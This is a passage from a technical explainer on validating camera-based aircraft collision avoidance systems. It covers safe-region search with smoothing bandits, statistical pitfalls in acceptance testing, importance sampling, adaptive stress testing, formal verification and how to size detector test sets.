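That balance requires similar numbers of runs on both sides, but the DKWUCB rule gives more runs to designs that look safe. Suppose a design fails in 32% of encounters, and two equally distant neighbours fail in 22% and 42%. With equal numbers of runs, the neighbours average the correct 32%. With 40 runs at the safer neighbour and 5 at the other, they average 24%, and the unsafe design looks safe. More runs in the same proportions would increase confidence in the estimate without making it more accurate, so only running the design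 itself can reveal the error.

### Using the same runs twice

The smoothed counts already include the design's own results at full weight, but the likelihood formula treats them as a prior that excludes those results. The method therefore tests each length partly on how well it predicts data already included in the counts.

Leaving the design's own runs out of p̂ and q̂ when calculating the likelihood would fix this, and the example shows how much difference it makes:

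| Design's own results | Probability of long length, as published | With own runs left out | Confidence, as published | With own runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 successes | 59% | 79% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2 successes, 2 failures | 30% | 16% | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Using the data twice makes the learning less decisive, so the method gives too much weight to misleading neighbours and too little to reliable ones. Here, the error excludes a design with four clean runs from the region. Correcting it would take little extra computation. The error affects only the choice of length, because the beta distribution for any given length counts each of the design's runs once.

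### Counting one run for many designs

Each run adds to the smoothed count of every nearby design. If each design on a 21 × 21 grid has one run and ℓ is two grid steps, a design in the middle of the grid has a smoothed count of about 25. The smoothed counts of all the designs add up to about 9,500, although the simulator performed only 441 runs.

This doesn't make any one estimate overconfident by itself. No weight exceeds 1, so a design's smoothed count can't be larger than the number of real runs behind it. If its neighbours had the same failure probability, the count would understate the evidence, since 20 equally informative runs at a weight of 0.6 count as only 12. An estimate becomes overconfident when the design borrows from safer neighbours.

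However, sharing results also makes errors cluster. A lucky series of runs at one design raises confidence in all the designs around it, so several of them may wrongly pass together. A method that keeps false acceptances to 5% on average could therefore produce none in most searches and a cluster of them in a few. Engineers can't treat passes at neighbouring designs as independent evidence.

Stricter thresholds make borrowing riskier. At γ = 10⁻⁶, a design needs about 3 million runs without a failure. If sharing multiplies each design's runs by 25, about 120,000 runs at each design would be enough. But a design that fails once in 100,000 encounters, ten times too often, has about a 30% chance of showing no failures in 120,000 runs. Its own results would then not show that its neighbours were safer. With 3 million runs of its own, it would fail about 30 times on average, and the error would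 be obvious.

### Results on the pendulum

To show the effect of smoothing alone, Katz and colleagues distributed 10,000 runs at random across the pendulum's 441 designs, an average of about 23 per design. For a design with a failure probability of 0.1, a failure rate estimated from 23 runs has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. After smoothing with a fixed length of 0.02, the estimates closely matched the true failure probabilities.

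With the same fixed length and the DKWUCB rule, the method found most of the safe region after 500 runs, about 0.011% of the 4.41 million used for the full grid. The plain bandit could have accepted at most two designs in 500 runs, because it would have used the first 441 to try each design once, and each acceptance at γ = 0.1 takes at least 27 more runs.

The kernel length chosen explains much of this speed. Slides from Katz's thesis defence plot the angle error from 0 to 0.2, so 21 evenly spaced values would be 0.01 apart. If the kernel leaves this error in its original units, a length of 0.02 covers two grid steps. Simulating each design once would then give a design in the middle of the grid about 25 smoothed runs, close to the 28 clean runs it needs to pass.

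After 2,000 runs, the estimated region contained two unsafe designs. Katz and colleagues point out that this is fewer than a confidence level of 0.95 would allow, but they also take it as a warning against setting the length too long. The search used a fixed length, so this result doesn't show how often the version with learned lengths accepts unsafe designs.

### The aircraft experiment

For the aircraft problem, the grid of 3,528 designs is made up as follows:

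| Characteristic | Range | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| x₀, where the detection line would reach zero | 1,000 to 3,000 m | 21 |
| y₀, the height of the line at zero distance | 0.8 to 1.2 | 21 |
| Horizontal field of view | 30° to 100° | 8 |

The full grid covers 35.28 million encounters drawn from the model by Corso and colleagues, and its results serve as the true safe region for γ = 0.3. With 10,000 encounters per design, a rate near 0.3 has a standard error of 0.0046, so the grid can't reliably classify designs with rates between about 0.291 and 0.309.

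Katz and colleagues ran each method five times, with δ = 0.95, and compared its region with the grid's. Precision is the share of accepted designs that are truly safe, and recall is the share of safe designs that the method accepted. Efficiency is the number of encounters the method needed to find the region.

| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process, 100 encounters per evaluation | Low recall, because it could not settle designs near the border |
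| Gaussian process, 5,000 encounters per evaluation | Better near the border but much less efficient |
| Threshold bandit, designs chosen at random | Much less efficient than with DKWUCB |
| Threshold bandit with DKWUCB | Much more efficient than random choice, but less than the smoothing bandit |
| Smoothing bandit with learned lengths | Most efficient, with high recall and a precision above 0.95 |

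The methods rank in this order because they use encounters differently. If half of the 3,528 designs were safe, a plain bandit would need at least eight clean encounters for each safe design and one encounter for each unsafe design, or about 16,000 in total (1,764 × 8 + 1,764). With the same number of encounters, the Gaussian process with large batches could evaluate only three designs. The smoothing bandit can need fewer than 16,000 because a design can pass partly on its neighbours' results.

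The method's precision matters more than its speed, since a fast method that accepts unsafe designs would be useless. Its precision was above 0.95 on both test problems, which suggests that borrowing results caused only small errors there. But an accepted design with a failure probability of 0.31 lowers precision as much as one with 0.6, so precision doesn't measure how dangerous the mistakes were. Failure probabilities also change gradually in a simulator where detection depends only on distance. They might change more sharply in one with rendered images, for example where the intruder becomes too small for the network to recognise.

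Five searches per method is also a small number. Wu (2024), in MIT lecture slides on evaluating reinforcement learning, says that even 5 to 20 runs are not enough to conclude which method is better. Performance in reinforcement learning varies a lot between runs, whereas each search here already combines many simulated encounters. Five searches can be enough when the difference is large. If all five searches with one method were faster than all five with another, the probability of that ordering by chance would be 1 in 252. But five searches could not show which method is faster when the difference is small, or reveal a cluster of false acceptances that appears in one search out of twenty.

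### Trade-offs in the aircraft's safe region

The detection curve allows a rough calculation of how the three characteristics trade off. Suppose two aircraft approach each other head-on, closing at 100 m/s. The camera captures images of the intruder at 950, 850 and 750 m, before the climb must start at about 725 m. Assume that one detection in these three images is enough to prevent the near mid-air collision and that misses are independent. A 60° lens has every intruder in view. If courses are spread evenly, a 50° lens has about five-sixths of intruders in view and a 40° lens has about two-thirds.

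The smallest x₀ on the grid that keeps the failure probability below 0.3 is then:

| y₀ | 50° lens | 60° lens or wider |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2,000 m | 1,500 m |
| 1.0 | 1,600 m | 1,300 m |
| 1.2 | 1,400 m | 1,200 m |

With a 40° lens, a third of encounters fail regardless of how the detector performs, so no combination is safe. A 50° lens can still be safe if detection falls off slowly enough with distance.

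The exact borders could differ in the full simulation. One detection may not be enough to complete a climb, which would shrink the region, while some aircraft already have vertical separation, which would enlarge it.

The calculation also shows why using one length per design is crude. At an x₀ of 1,500 m and a y₀ of 0.8, widening the lens from 50° to 60° cuts the failure probability from 0.40 to 0.28, but widening it to 70° has no further effect. Increasing x₀ from 1,400 to 1,500 m with a 60° lens cuts the probability from 0.32 to 0.28. The estimate for a design with a 50° lens should therefore rely heavily on results from other 50° designs with a similar x₀, but very little on results from designs with a 60° lens. The method sets the relative scale of the characteristics once for the whole grid and learns only an overall length for each design. Near the 50° border, it must therefore share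 either too much across lenses or too little along x₀. Learning a separate length for each characteristic would avoid this, but would require estimating more quantities from the same runs.

### Related and later methods

There is no proof that the lengths the smoothing bandit learns are short enough. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* addresses a similar weakness in safe Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best settings of a system while avoiding unsafe ones. Such methods usually assume a known limit on the function's norm, a measure of how sharply it can vary, although there is no reliable way to know this limit in advance. The paper's algorithm estimates the norm from data with statistical guarantees and is still provably safe. Its tests included a real inverted pendulum. A camera designer doesn't need the cautious search, because simulating unsafe designs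 does no harm, but a similar guarantee on smoothness would make it easier to justify accepting designs after only a few runs.

Choosing each run based on earlier results creates another statistical problem, because designs that do badly in early runs get fewer later runs to correct their estimates. *Kernel Single-Index Bandits* (2026) builds confidence intervals for kernel estimates when a bandit chooses its own data. In its simulations of 1,000 rounds, the algorithm tries the arms in turn for the first 50 rounds, then makes a random choice with a probability that falls from about 3% to 1%. A smoothing bandit could also assign a few per cent of its runs to randomly chosen designs, including ones it has already accepted, which would give untested designs some results of their own. The 2026 intervals would still need adapting, since they apply to the expected reward of an arm in a given situation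 and not to a whole region of safe designs.

Smoothing was used in bandits before the 2023 study. *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (2019) proves bounds on regret when the learner competes with policies that spread each choice over nearby actions. It also shows that no algorithm can achieve the lowest possible regret for every smoothing kernel at once, so not knowing the right amount of smoothing leads to higher regret. These results don't carry over directly to safe regions, because a neighbourhood can be safe on average while the design at its centre is not, and a developer needs to know whether the particular camera that will fly is safe.

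*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) aims for the same kind of requirement without searching a grid of designs. It starts from the top-down safety assessment that aviation already uses and relates it to the metrics in a model's performance requirements. This approach fits more easily into existing certification work, but the smoothing bandit has the advantage of using simulations of how the detector, avoidance logic and aircraft interact, including combinations of characteristics that an analyst might not think to examine.

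## Checking the estimated region before relying on it

An estimated safe region can be wrong because the search accepted a design after a lucky series of runs, because real traffic differs from the simulated traffic, or because η leaves out something about the detector that affects safety. Running the same search for longer can correct only the first problem, so engineers need other checks for the other two.

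### Fresh encounters for designs near the border

The check that takes the least computation is to rerun the accepted designs on the region's border with new encounters. The original runs can't be used for this check because the search accepted these designs for their good results in those runs. With γ = 0.3, a plain threshold bandit accepts a design after eight runs without a failure, so the measured failure rate is zero even if the true rate is 20%.

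Suppose 200 accepted designs have a rejected neighbour on the grid. Simulating each one in 2,000 new encounters takes 400,000 runs, about 1% of the full grid. For a design at the threshold of 0.3, the measured rate has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/2,000), or 0.010. A single design therefore passes with 95% confidence if its measured rate is below 0.283.

That limit is too lenient for 200 designs. If all of them were on the threshold, about ten would pass by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of designs. It lowers the limit to 0.264 and keeps the probability of any false pass below 5%, but it also excludes many safe designs with failure probabilities of 0.27 or 0.28 from the region.

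Errors can also occur deeper inside the estimated region, because a smoothing bandit may accept a whole cluster of designs after one lucky series of simulations. Engineers can look for these errors by retesting 100 accepted designs chosen at random. If all 100 prove safe, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the accepted designs are unsafe.

### What 95% confidence covers

The confidence level δ = 0.95 applies to each design separately. If a search accepts 1,000 of the 3,528 aircraft designs, each with exactly 95% confidence, about 50 of them should be unsafe, and at least one almost certainly will be.

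The 5% is an average over the whole region, but the unsafe designs are concentrated near the border. A developer will tend to pick a design there because longer detection ranges and more reliable detectors cost more. The risk for that design is then higher than 5%.

Engineers who can tolerate a few unsafe designs in the region may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the share of designs in the region that are unsafe. This excludes fewer safe designs than the Bonferroni correction does. Katz and colleagues cite a 2018 bandit algorithm by Jamieson and Jain that controls this rate, but their own acceptance rule does not correct for the number of designs.

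### Stopping as soon as a design passes

The bandit checks a design after every run and stops as soon as it passes, which gives an unsafe design many chances to pass. A design that fails in 35% of encounters has a 3.2% chance (0.65⁸) of completing its first eight runs without a failure. A design that fails early can still pass later, and the table shows how its total chance of passing grows if the search keeps running it.

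| True failure probability | Passes after 8 runs | Passes at some point within 32 runs | Passes a single check after 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.8% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| 0.35 | 3.2% | 6.8% | 1.3% |

The 35% design is about five times as likely to pass with repeated checking as with a single check at the end. A design exactly on the threshold would be certain to pass eventually if checking continued indefinitely.

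In a Bayesian analysis, stopping early doesn't matter if the prior matches how failure probabilities are actually spread over the grid. Bayes' rule uses only the prior and the results, so eight clean runs give 96% confidence whether the engineer planned eight runs or stopped because the confidence was high enough. Under the same condition, testing many designs isn't a problem either, as long as the engineer only wants the average share of unsafe designs to be small.

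Suppose the search uses its uniform prior, but the grid contains only designs that fail in 20% of encounters, which are safe, and designs that fail in 35%, which are not:

| Share of unsafe designs on the grid | Share of unsafe designs among those with eight clean runs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 63% |

The stated confidence is 96% in both cases. A smoothing bandit depends even more on its model, because it also uses results from other designs.

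Engineers can check the results after every run and still limit the probability of error, whatever the prior. One way is to give each design a score that starts at 1. Each success multiplies the score by 8/7, each failure multiplies it by 2/3, and the design passes when its score reaches 20. For a design that fails in 30% of encounters, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 8/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 1, so the expected score stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a design ever passes is at most 1 in 20, however often engineers check. The same limit applies to any design that fails more often. Confidence sequences extend this idea by giving a range for the failure probability that remains valid after every run.

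With this rule, a design needs 23 clean runs to pass instead of eight. To cover all 3,528 designs at once, the engineer can raise the target to 20 × 3,528 = 70,560, which takes 84 clean runs. These multipliers suit designs that fail in about 20% of encounters. Designs that fail in more than about 25% would rarely pass with them, so they need multipliers closer to 1 and many more runs. The guarantee also covers only a design's own runs, so results borrowed from other designs can't count towards its score. A sensible approach is to use the smoothing bandit to propose a region quickly, then a test like this one to confirm the designs that matter.

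### Changing the traffic, the avoidance logic and the weather

Testing the estimated region on new encounters from the same simulator does not check the simulator's assumptions. Katz and colleagues estimated the aircraft's safe region for one encounter model and one avoidance logic. The next check is to change the encounter model and the avoidance logic and see whether the region's boundary moves.

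The rough calculation used earlier for a 60° lens shows how far it can move. At a closing speed of 100 m/s, it gave the camera three images of the intruder before the climb. At 130 m/s, which is typical of AVOIDDS, the climb must start at about 910 m, which leaves time for one image at, say, 950 m. The smallest x₀ that keeps the failure probability below 0.3 changes as follows:

| y₀ | Closing at 100 m/s | Closing at 130 m/s |
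|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1,500 m | None on the grid |
| 1.0 | 1,300 m | None on the grid |
| 1.2 | 1,200 m | 2,300 m |

Most of the region disappears when speed increases by 30%, partly because the detection model cuts off at 1,000 m. An engineer who saw this result should first extend that cut-off. If the region still moved a lot, the requirement would have to state the traffic it applies to, or keep only the designs that are safe in every plausible kind of traffic.

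A change in the avoidance manoeuvre can have a similar effect. An ownship that could climb at only 500 ft/min (2.5 m/s) instead of 8 m/s would need about 20 seconds to gain 50 m. Against an intruder at the same altitude, it would have to start climbing when the intruder was about 2.1 km away. No design on the grid detects anything at that distance.

When the simulator draws detections from a curve, weather changes the detector's own η rather than the region. At x₀ = 1,300 m and y₀ = 1, the failure probability in the rough calculation is 0.28. If low cloud cuts every detection rate by a tenth, about the difference in recall between high cirrus and stratus for the main AVOIDDS detector, the failure probability rises to 0.32, which puts the detector outside the region. Engineers should therefore measure η separately in each kind of weather.

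Testers can also choose hard cases. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues describe stress tests that vary vertical rates, accelerations and miss distances to create the worst situations for the system. These tests show where the system fails, but not how often it would fail in service.

### Estimating rare failures

When failures are rare, plain simulation needs too many runs. Importance sampling simulates dangerous encounters more often than they occur, then gives each one less weight:

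P_fail ≈ (1/n) × Σ w(x) f(x), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Here x is an encounter, p(x) is its probability in real traffic, q(x) is its probability in the simulation, and f(x) is 1 if the encounter ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, the intruder suddenly climbs in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and a tenth of those end in an NMAC, so the failure probability is 0.0001. An engineer simulates 1,000 encounters and makes the intruder climb in half of them. Each encounter with a climb gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 fail, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, with a relative error of about 14%. Plain simulation would need more than 500,000 encounters to be as precise.

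*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) states that the method is unbiased only if the simulation can produce every kind of failure that real traffic can. Even when this condition holds, the estimate can mislead an engineer. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 encounters without a sudden climb also ends in an NMAC. Almost certainly, none of the 500 simulated encounters of this kind would end in one, and the estimate would be about 9% too low. If one did, its weight of nearly 2 would make the estimate about 19 times too high.

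The engineer in the example already knew that sudden climbs were dangerous. The cross-entropy method finds the dangerous encounters step by step. Suppose x is the intruder's vertical acceleration, measured in standard deviations from its mean, and the encounter fails if x exceeds 4. The true failure probability is 0.00003. The method proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 values from the real distribution, with mean 0, and keep the largest tenth. Their mean is about 1.8.
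2. Draw 1,000 values around 1.8, keep the largest tenth and average them using the importance weights. The mean moves to about 3.3.
3. Draw 1,000 values around 3.3. More than a tenth now exceed 4, so keep all the failures. Their weighted mean is about 4.2.
4. Draw a final 1,000 values around 4.2 and apply the importance-sampling formula. About 59% of them fail.

The final estimate has a relative error of about 7% after 4,000 runs, whereas plain simulation would need about 7 million runs to match that. The method has to rank safe runs by how close they came to failure, so recording only success or failure isn't enough. A collision avoidance simulator can use the miss distance to rank them.

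Real encounters have many random inputs at every time step, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step. Over 50 steps, a weight of 0.9 per step gives a run weight of 0.005, and a weight of 1.1 per step gives 117. According to Delecki and colleagues, the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of random inputs unless the simulated distribution is well chosen. Their method trains a small neural network to choose the disturbances at each step based on the current state. In a test on a pendulum with random torques, all 200 ordinary simulations were safe, but their method found failures in both directions. They report more accurate estimates on four test systems than plain simulation and earlier importance-sampling methods gave.

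### Bayesian safety validation of a runway detector

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. X-Plane generated each image from the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. An image counted as a failure if the network missed the runway.

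Because the result is only pass or fail, the standard cross-entropy method can't rank the images. Bayesian safety validation fits a Gaussian process to the results, which predicts whether the network will fail at any angle and distance. Each round adds three images:

- one where the prediction is uncertain;
- one near the predicted border between success and failure;
- one from the predicted failure region, with likelier approaches chosen more often.

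After 333 rounds, the network had failed on 571 of 999 images. The search was designed to find failures, so this 57% rate overstates how often the network misses the runway. Moss and colleagues weighted the predicted failures by how likely each approach is and estimated a failure probability of 0.0058, which would give about six expected failures in 999 ordinarily sampled images. The estimate settled after just over 400 images.

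The true failure probability of the runway detector is unknown. On three artificial problems with known answers, the estimates after 999 runs were within 1% of the truth. This is good evidence for the method when there are only two inputs. An encounter between two aircraft has many more inputs, and a Gaussian process needs far more runs to cover them.

The estimated failure probability also depends on how common each approach is assumed to be. Moss and colleagues assume an average glide slope of 3° with a standard deviation of 0.5°. With a standard deviation of 1°, approaches steeper than 5° would be about 700 times as common, and any failures there would add that much more to the estimate. They warn that the estimate depends heavily on this assumption and recommend fitting it to flight data. Their work was supplementing the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft, and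 for that purpose the map of where the network fails may be more useful than the probability, since the map doesn't depend on how common each approach is.

### Searching for failures that the parameters hide

Two detectors with the same η can fail in different encounters. One may lose the intruder against mountains and the other in fog. Adaptive stress testing searches the simulator itself for such failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as a search for the most likely path to a failure.

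The search controls the random events in the simulation, such as sensor errors and the intruder's accelerations. At each time step, it chooses an event and receives the logarithm of that event's probability as a reward, so less likely events earn lower rewards. A run that ends without an NMAC receives a large penalty. The most likely sequence of events that causes an NMAC therefore has the highest total reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm repeats the simulation many times and concentrates on the choices that have led to high rewards.

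For example, one path to an NMAC might need a single sensor error of three standard deviations, and another might need ten successive errors of one standard deviation each. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the first path loses 3²/2 = 4.5 in log-probability compared with no errors, and the second loses 10 × 1²/2 = 5. The search would favour the path with one large error.

Some simulators don't expose their internal state. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the search for ACAS X handled this by choosing the seeds of the random number generators instead of controlling each event directly. Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X prototypes this way in encounters with two and three aircraft and reported the most likely NMACs to the developers. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues,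 2020) applied the method outside collision avoidance and found more failures, and more likely ones, than the baseline methods did.

Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version, which runs two systems in parallel and looks for encounters where only one fails. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS. For a camera system, engineers could run the real network alongside the detection curve that stands in for it. Any encounter where the network leads to an NMAC and the curve doesn't would point to something missing from η, such as long runs of misses. But even a long search that finds no such encounter doesn't prove that none exists.

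*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) searches for the weather and scenery in which an existing aircraft detector, AirTrack, fails. It describes each scene with one keyword from each of five categories: time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather. This gives 3 × 4 × 6 × 4 × 5 = 1,440 combinations. A large language model chooses which combination to test, and the image generator GPT-4o creates a matching scene from templates based on real footage. *AutoODD* then animates the scene with recorded aircraft tracks, because AirTrack needs successive frames.

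The method used Gaussian processes to track which keywords led to failures. In a set fraction of steps, it overrode the language model and tested the keyword combination with the highest predicted chance of failure. On AirTrack, this version found failures faster than a version that tested random combinations in those steps, and it found many more failures than a version with no override. Letting the language model decide when to consult the Gaussian processes worked much worse, partly because the model sometimes repeated earlier tests.

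The advantage depends on failures having a pattern. Martin and colleagues also tested networks that recognise coloured digits, after removing some examples from the training data. The search did much better when they had removed every example of one digit or one colour than when they had removed ten random digit-colour pairs. Weather probably produces patterns, since fog that hides an aircraft over a city should also hide it over fields.

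Failures found by AutoODD still need checking, because the detector may have missed the aircraft due to a flaw in the generated image, and some combinations of conditions, such as snow in summer, rarely occur. AutoODD also tests only the detector and doesn't simulate the ownship's manoeuvres, but engineers can run full encounters in the worst conditions it finds. Suppose a design fails in 20% of encounters in the tested conditions, but the detector never detects the aircraft in untested conditions that make up 5% of flights. Including those conditions raises the overall failure probability only to 0.24, which is still below a γ of 0.3, even though the system gives no protection on those flights.

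### What proof can add

All these checks test only a sample of the possible encounters. Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds in every case covered by its assumptions, and it has worked well for small collision avoidance networks. These networks replace the ACAS X table, so they take a handful of numbers as input instead of images.

To build a Safety Net for such a network, engineers compare its output with the original table at every grid point and store the correct advisory in a smaller table wherever the two disagree. In flight, the software checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built Safety Nets for two open-source logics, one for turns (horizontal) and one for climbs and descents (vertical). In the best configurations, the network was right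 for at least 97% of the original table's entries. The whole system took up less than a tenth of the original storage for the vertical logic and little more than a thousandth for the horizontal one.

The combined system is correct at every grid point by construction. Most real situations fall between grid points, where this guarantee doesn't apply unless the software first rounds the inputs. Earlier Safety Nets covered whole boxes between grid points, but were verified for only one time to closest approach and fixed speeds. Exact verification tools have similar limits. Christensen and colleagues report that Reluplex, one of the first such tools, proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, but that its computing time grows exponentially with network size.

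Neither part of the Safety Net approach works for images. Even at 10 × 10 pixels with 256 grey levels, there are about 10²⁴¹ possible images, far too many to check. There is also no table of correct answers to compare with, because nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show an aircraft.

One way around this is to train a generative network as a model of the camera. It turns a few numbers, such as the aircraft's position, into a realistic image, which is then fed to the perception network. A verification tool then has to consider only those few numbers. The proof applies only to images the generator can produce, so it does not cover an intruder against a dark hillside if the generator never produces one.

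Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, calculate the image from the geometry of the camera and a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking, instead of using a trained generator. They then train a network to estimate the camera's position and orientation, with a guaranteed limit on the error. In tests with real images of a traffic sign, the errors agreed with the guaranteed limit. The guarantee requires a black-and-white image, a fully visible object, a limited range of camera positions and no more than a set amount of pixel noise. Different positions must also produce distinguishable images. An approaching aircraft meets few of these conditions because it isn't flat, its type is unknown, and at a distance it covers only a few pixels. The method looks much better suited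 to landing than to collision avoidance.

A perception contract applies the assume-guarantee reasoning described earlier, which leaves the image out of the proof altogether. Engineers prove only that the aircraft is safe whenever the detector meets a stated requirement. For example, a contract might require the detector to find every intruder within two seconds of its coming within 1,000 m. At a closing speed of v, the intruder is then still at least 1,000 − 2v metres away. An ownship that climbs at 8 m/s must start by 100 + 6.25v metres to gain 50 m in time. The contract therefore prevents an NMAC with any intruder in level, head-on flight if

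1,000 − 2v ≥ 100 + 6.25v

which holds for closing speeds up to 109 m/s. The proof covers every such encounter without simulating any, and also shows exactly where it stops. The fastest pairs in the encounter model of Corso and colleagues close at 110 m/s, so they are just outside it.

It is difficult to show that a real network satisfies the contract. Santa Cruz and colleagues note that existing methods give only probabilistic guarantees. If a detector meets the two-second limit in all of 3,000 independent approaches, engineers can be 95% confident that it violates the contract in fewer than 0.1% of approaches like those.

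Conformal prediction, which some of these methods use, sets the limit from the data instead. Engineers might record the distance at first detection in 999 approaches and take the 50th shortest. In a new approach, the probability that the detector first finds the intruder at a shorter distance is at most 5%. This guarantee needs no assumptions about how the network works, but it holds only if the new approach comes from the same mix of traffic and weather as the recorded ones.

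## Choosing, retraining and accepting a detector

Engineers measure a real detector's performance characteristics η and check that they lie inside the safe region with a margin. If they don't, the engineers change or retrain the detector. A detector that passes still needs testing in simulated and real encounters, because η doesn't fully describe its behaviour.

### How many images the measurement takes

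Suppose the aircraft is safe only if the detector finds at least 75% of intruders at 500 m, and in a test it finds 80%. The true rate could still be below 75%. With one-sided 95% confidence, the true rate is at least about

p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of independent images. For this lower bound to reach 0.75 when p is 0.8, the engineers need

n = 1.645² × 0.8 × 0.2/0.05²

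or about 174 images. A stricter version of the test uses the standard error of a detector that finds exactly 75%, and it needs 203.

The closer the observed rate is to the requirement, the more images are needed to show that the detector meets it. An observed rate of 85% needs 35 images, but 78% needs 516. The engineers don't know in advance which rate they will observe. With 174 images, a detector must score about 80% to pass, and one whose true rate is exactly 80% will do so only about half the time. Raising that chance to 90% takes about 600 images.

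The 174 images also cover only one distance. To be 95% confident about eight distances at once, engineers can use the Bonferroni correction described earlier, which raises the number to 400 images per distance.

These images have to come from different approaches. A camera that takes ten images per second can photograph an intruder ten times while it is close to 500 m away, but whatever hides the intruder in one image probably hides it in the others too. If the results of any two images from one approach have a correlation of 0.5, the engineers need 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as many images, or 957 images from 96 approaches. If all ten images always give the same result, they need 174 approaches, because nine of the ten images from each approach add no information.

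The simplest plan is to use one image per approach at each distance. The approaches should also cover the places, weather and aircraft types that the detector will encounter, because 174 approaches flown on one sunny afternoon provide little evidence of how it performs in haze.

Reusing a test set causes a similar problem. If a developer trains 20 networks that all find exactly 75% of intruders, and tests each with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 64%. A developer who keeps retraining until a network passes therefore needs new images for the final test.

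### Placing the detector in the region

An earlier example fitted the detection line x₀ = 2,000 m, y₀ = 0.95 below a detector's measured rates. Suppose each of those rates came from 400 independent images. To be 95% confident about all four distances at once, the engineers fit the line below the lower bounds instead, which reduces y₀ to 0.87:

| Distance | Measured rate | Lower bound | Line with y₀ = 0.87 |
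|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 500 m | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 700 m | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 900 m | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The third characteristic is the field of view. Suppose it is nominally 60° but varies between 58° and 62° from lens to lens. The ranges for the three characteristics form a box, and the true η could be anywhere in it, so the whole box has to lie inside the safe region. If improving a characteristic never makes the aircraft less safe, engineers only have to check the worst corner, which here is x₀ = 2,000 m, y₀ = 0.87 and a 58° field of view.

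That corner isn't on the grid of the 2023 study by Katz and colleagues, who use the nearest grid point for designs in between. For acceptance, it is safer to round each value down, to a y₀ of 0.86 and a 50° lens. For this rounded design, the earlier rough calculation, with three images of a head-on intruder closing at 100 m/s, gives a failure probability of 0.27, just below the threshold γ of 0.3. Rounding the lens down by 8° adds about 0.11 to the estimate, so simulating the 58° lens directly would give about 0.16.

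The box only accounts for errors in measuring η. Engineers also need a margin for runs of missed detections, camera wear and weather that the test images didn't include. They should set this margin in terms of failure probability, because the same change in η affects it much more in some parts of the region than in others. For example, they might require a failure probability below 0.2 at the worst corner, which the 58° design would meet. If all its detection rates then fell by a fifth, its failure probability would rise to 0.25, still below γ. A fall of a third would raise it to 0.32.

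The estimate of the region has its own uncertainty. If engineers are 95% confident that η lies in the box and 95% confident that the worst corner is safe, they can claim both with only 90% confidence. Requiring 97.5% confidence in each restores the overall 95%.

The box should come with a limit on false alarms. *Conflict Detection, Resolution, and Collision Avoidance for Decentralized UAV Autonomy* (2026), a review, cites research by the ASSURE alliance on avoiding aircraft that don't broadcast their position, which found that performance often depends mainly on detection range, field of view, false alarms and the size, weight and power of the equipment. The review concludes that a detector's performance is meaningful only alongside these limits.

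### When the detector falls outside

The region also helps a developer decide what to improve. Suppose a detector has an x₀ of 1,300 m, a y₀ of 0.8 and a 60° lens. In the rough calculation, its failure probability is 0.38. A wider lens wouldn't help, because 60° already covers every intruder in these encounters. Raising x₀ to 1,500 m or y₀ to 1.0 would lower the failure probability to 0.28.

A camera with more pixels could do this. So could a lower confidence threshold, but it would cause more false alarms. The developer can also retrain the network. Ordinary training treats a miss at 100 m, where it is too late to manoeuvre, much like a miss at 800 m. The risk-driven training of Corso and colleagues concentrates on the misses most likely to cause a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

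### Calculating the risk of an error

Corso and colleagues replace the detector with the small error model described earlier, which gives the probability of a miss in each situation. They then set up a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and an action. Here the action is the detector's error ε, which is 0 if the detector finds the intruder and 1 if it doesn't. After a miss, the avoidance logic behaves as if there were no intruder, and the aircraft fly on.

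The cost of an encounter depends on the altitude difference h, in metres, at the moment when the aircraft lose horizontal separation:

cost = 150 − |h|

The cost is highest, at 150, when the two aircraft are at the same altitude, and zero when they are 150 m apart vertically. The risk function ρ(s, ε) is the expected cost if the detector makes error ε in state s and its later errors follow the error model. The calculation works backwards from the end of the encounter, as for the ACAS X table, and takes less than ten seconds on a single processor. It stores the whole distribution of costs for each state and error, using 50 cost levels.

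The whole distribution is useful because the error model will not match the new detector exactly. To be cautious, Corso and colleagues can use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes for a chosen α. With α = 0, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 1, it approaches the worst case.

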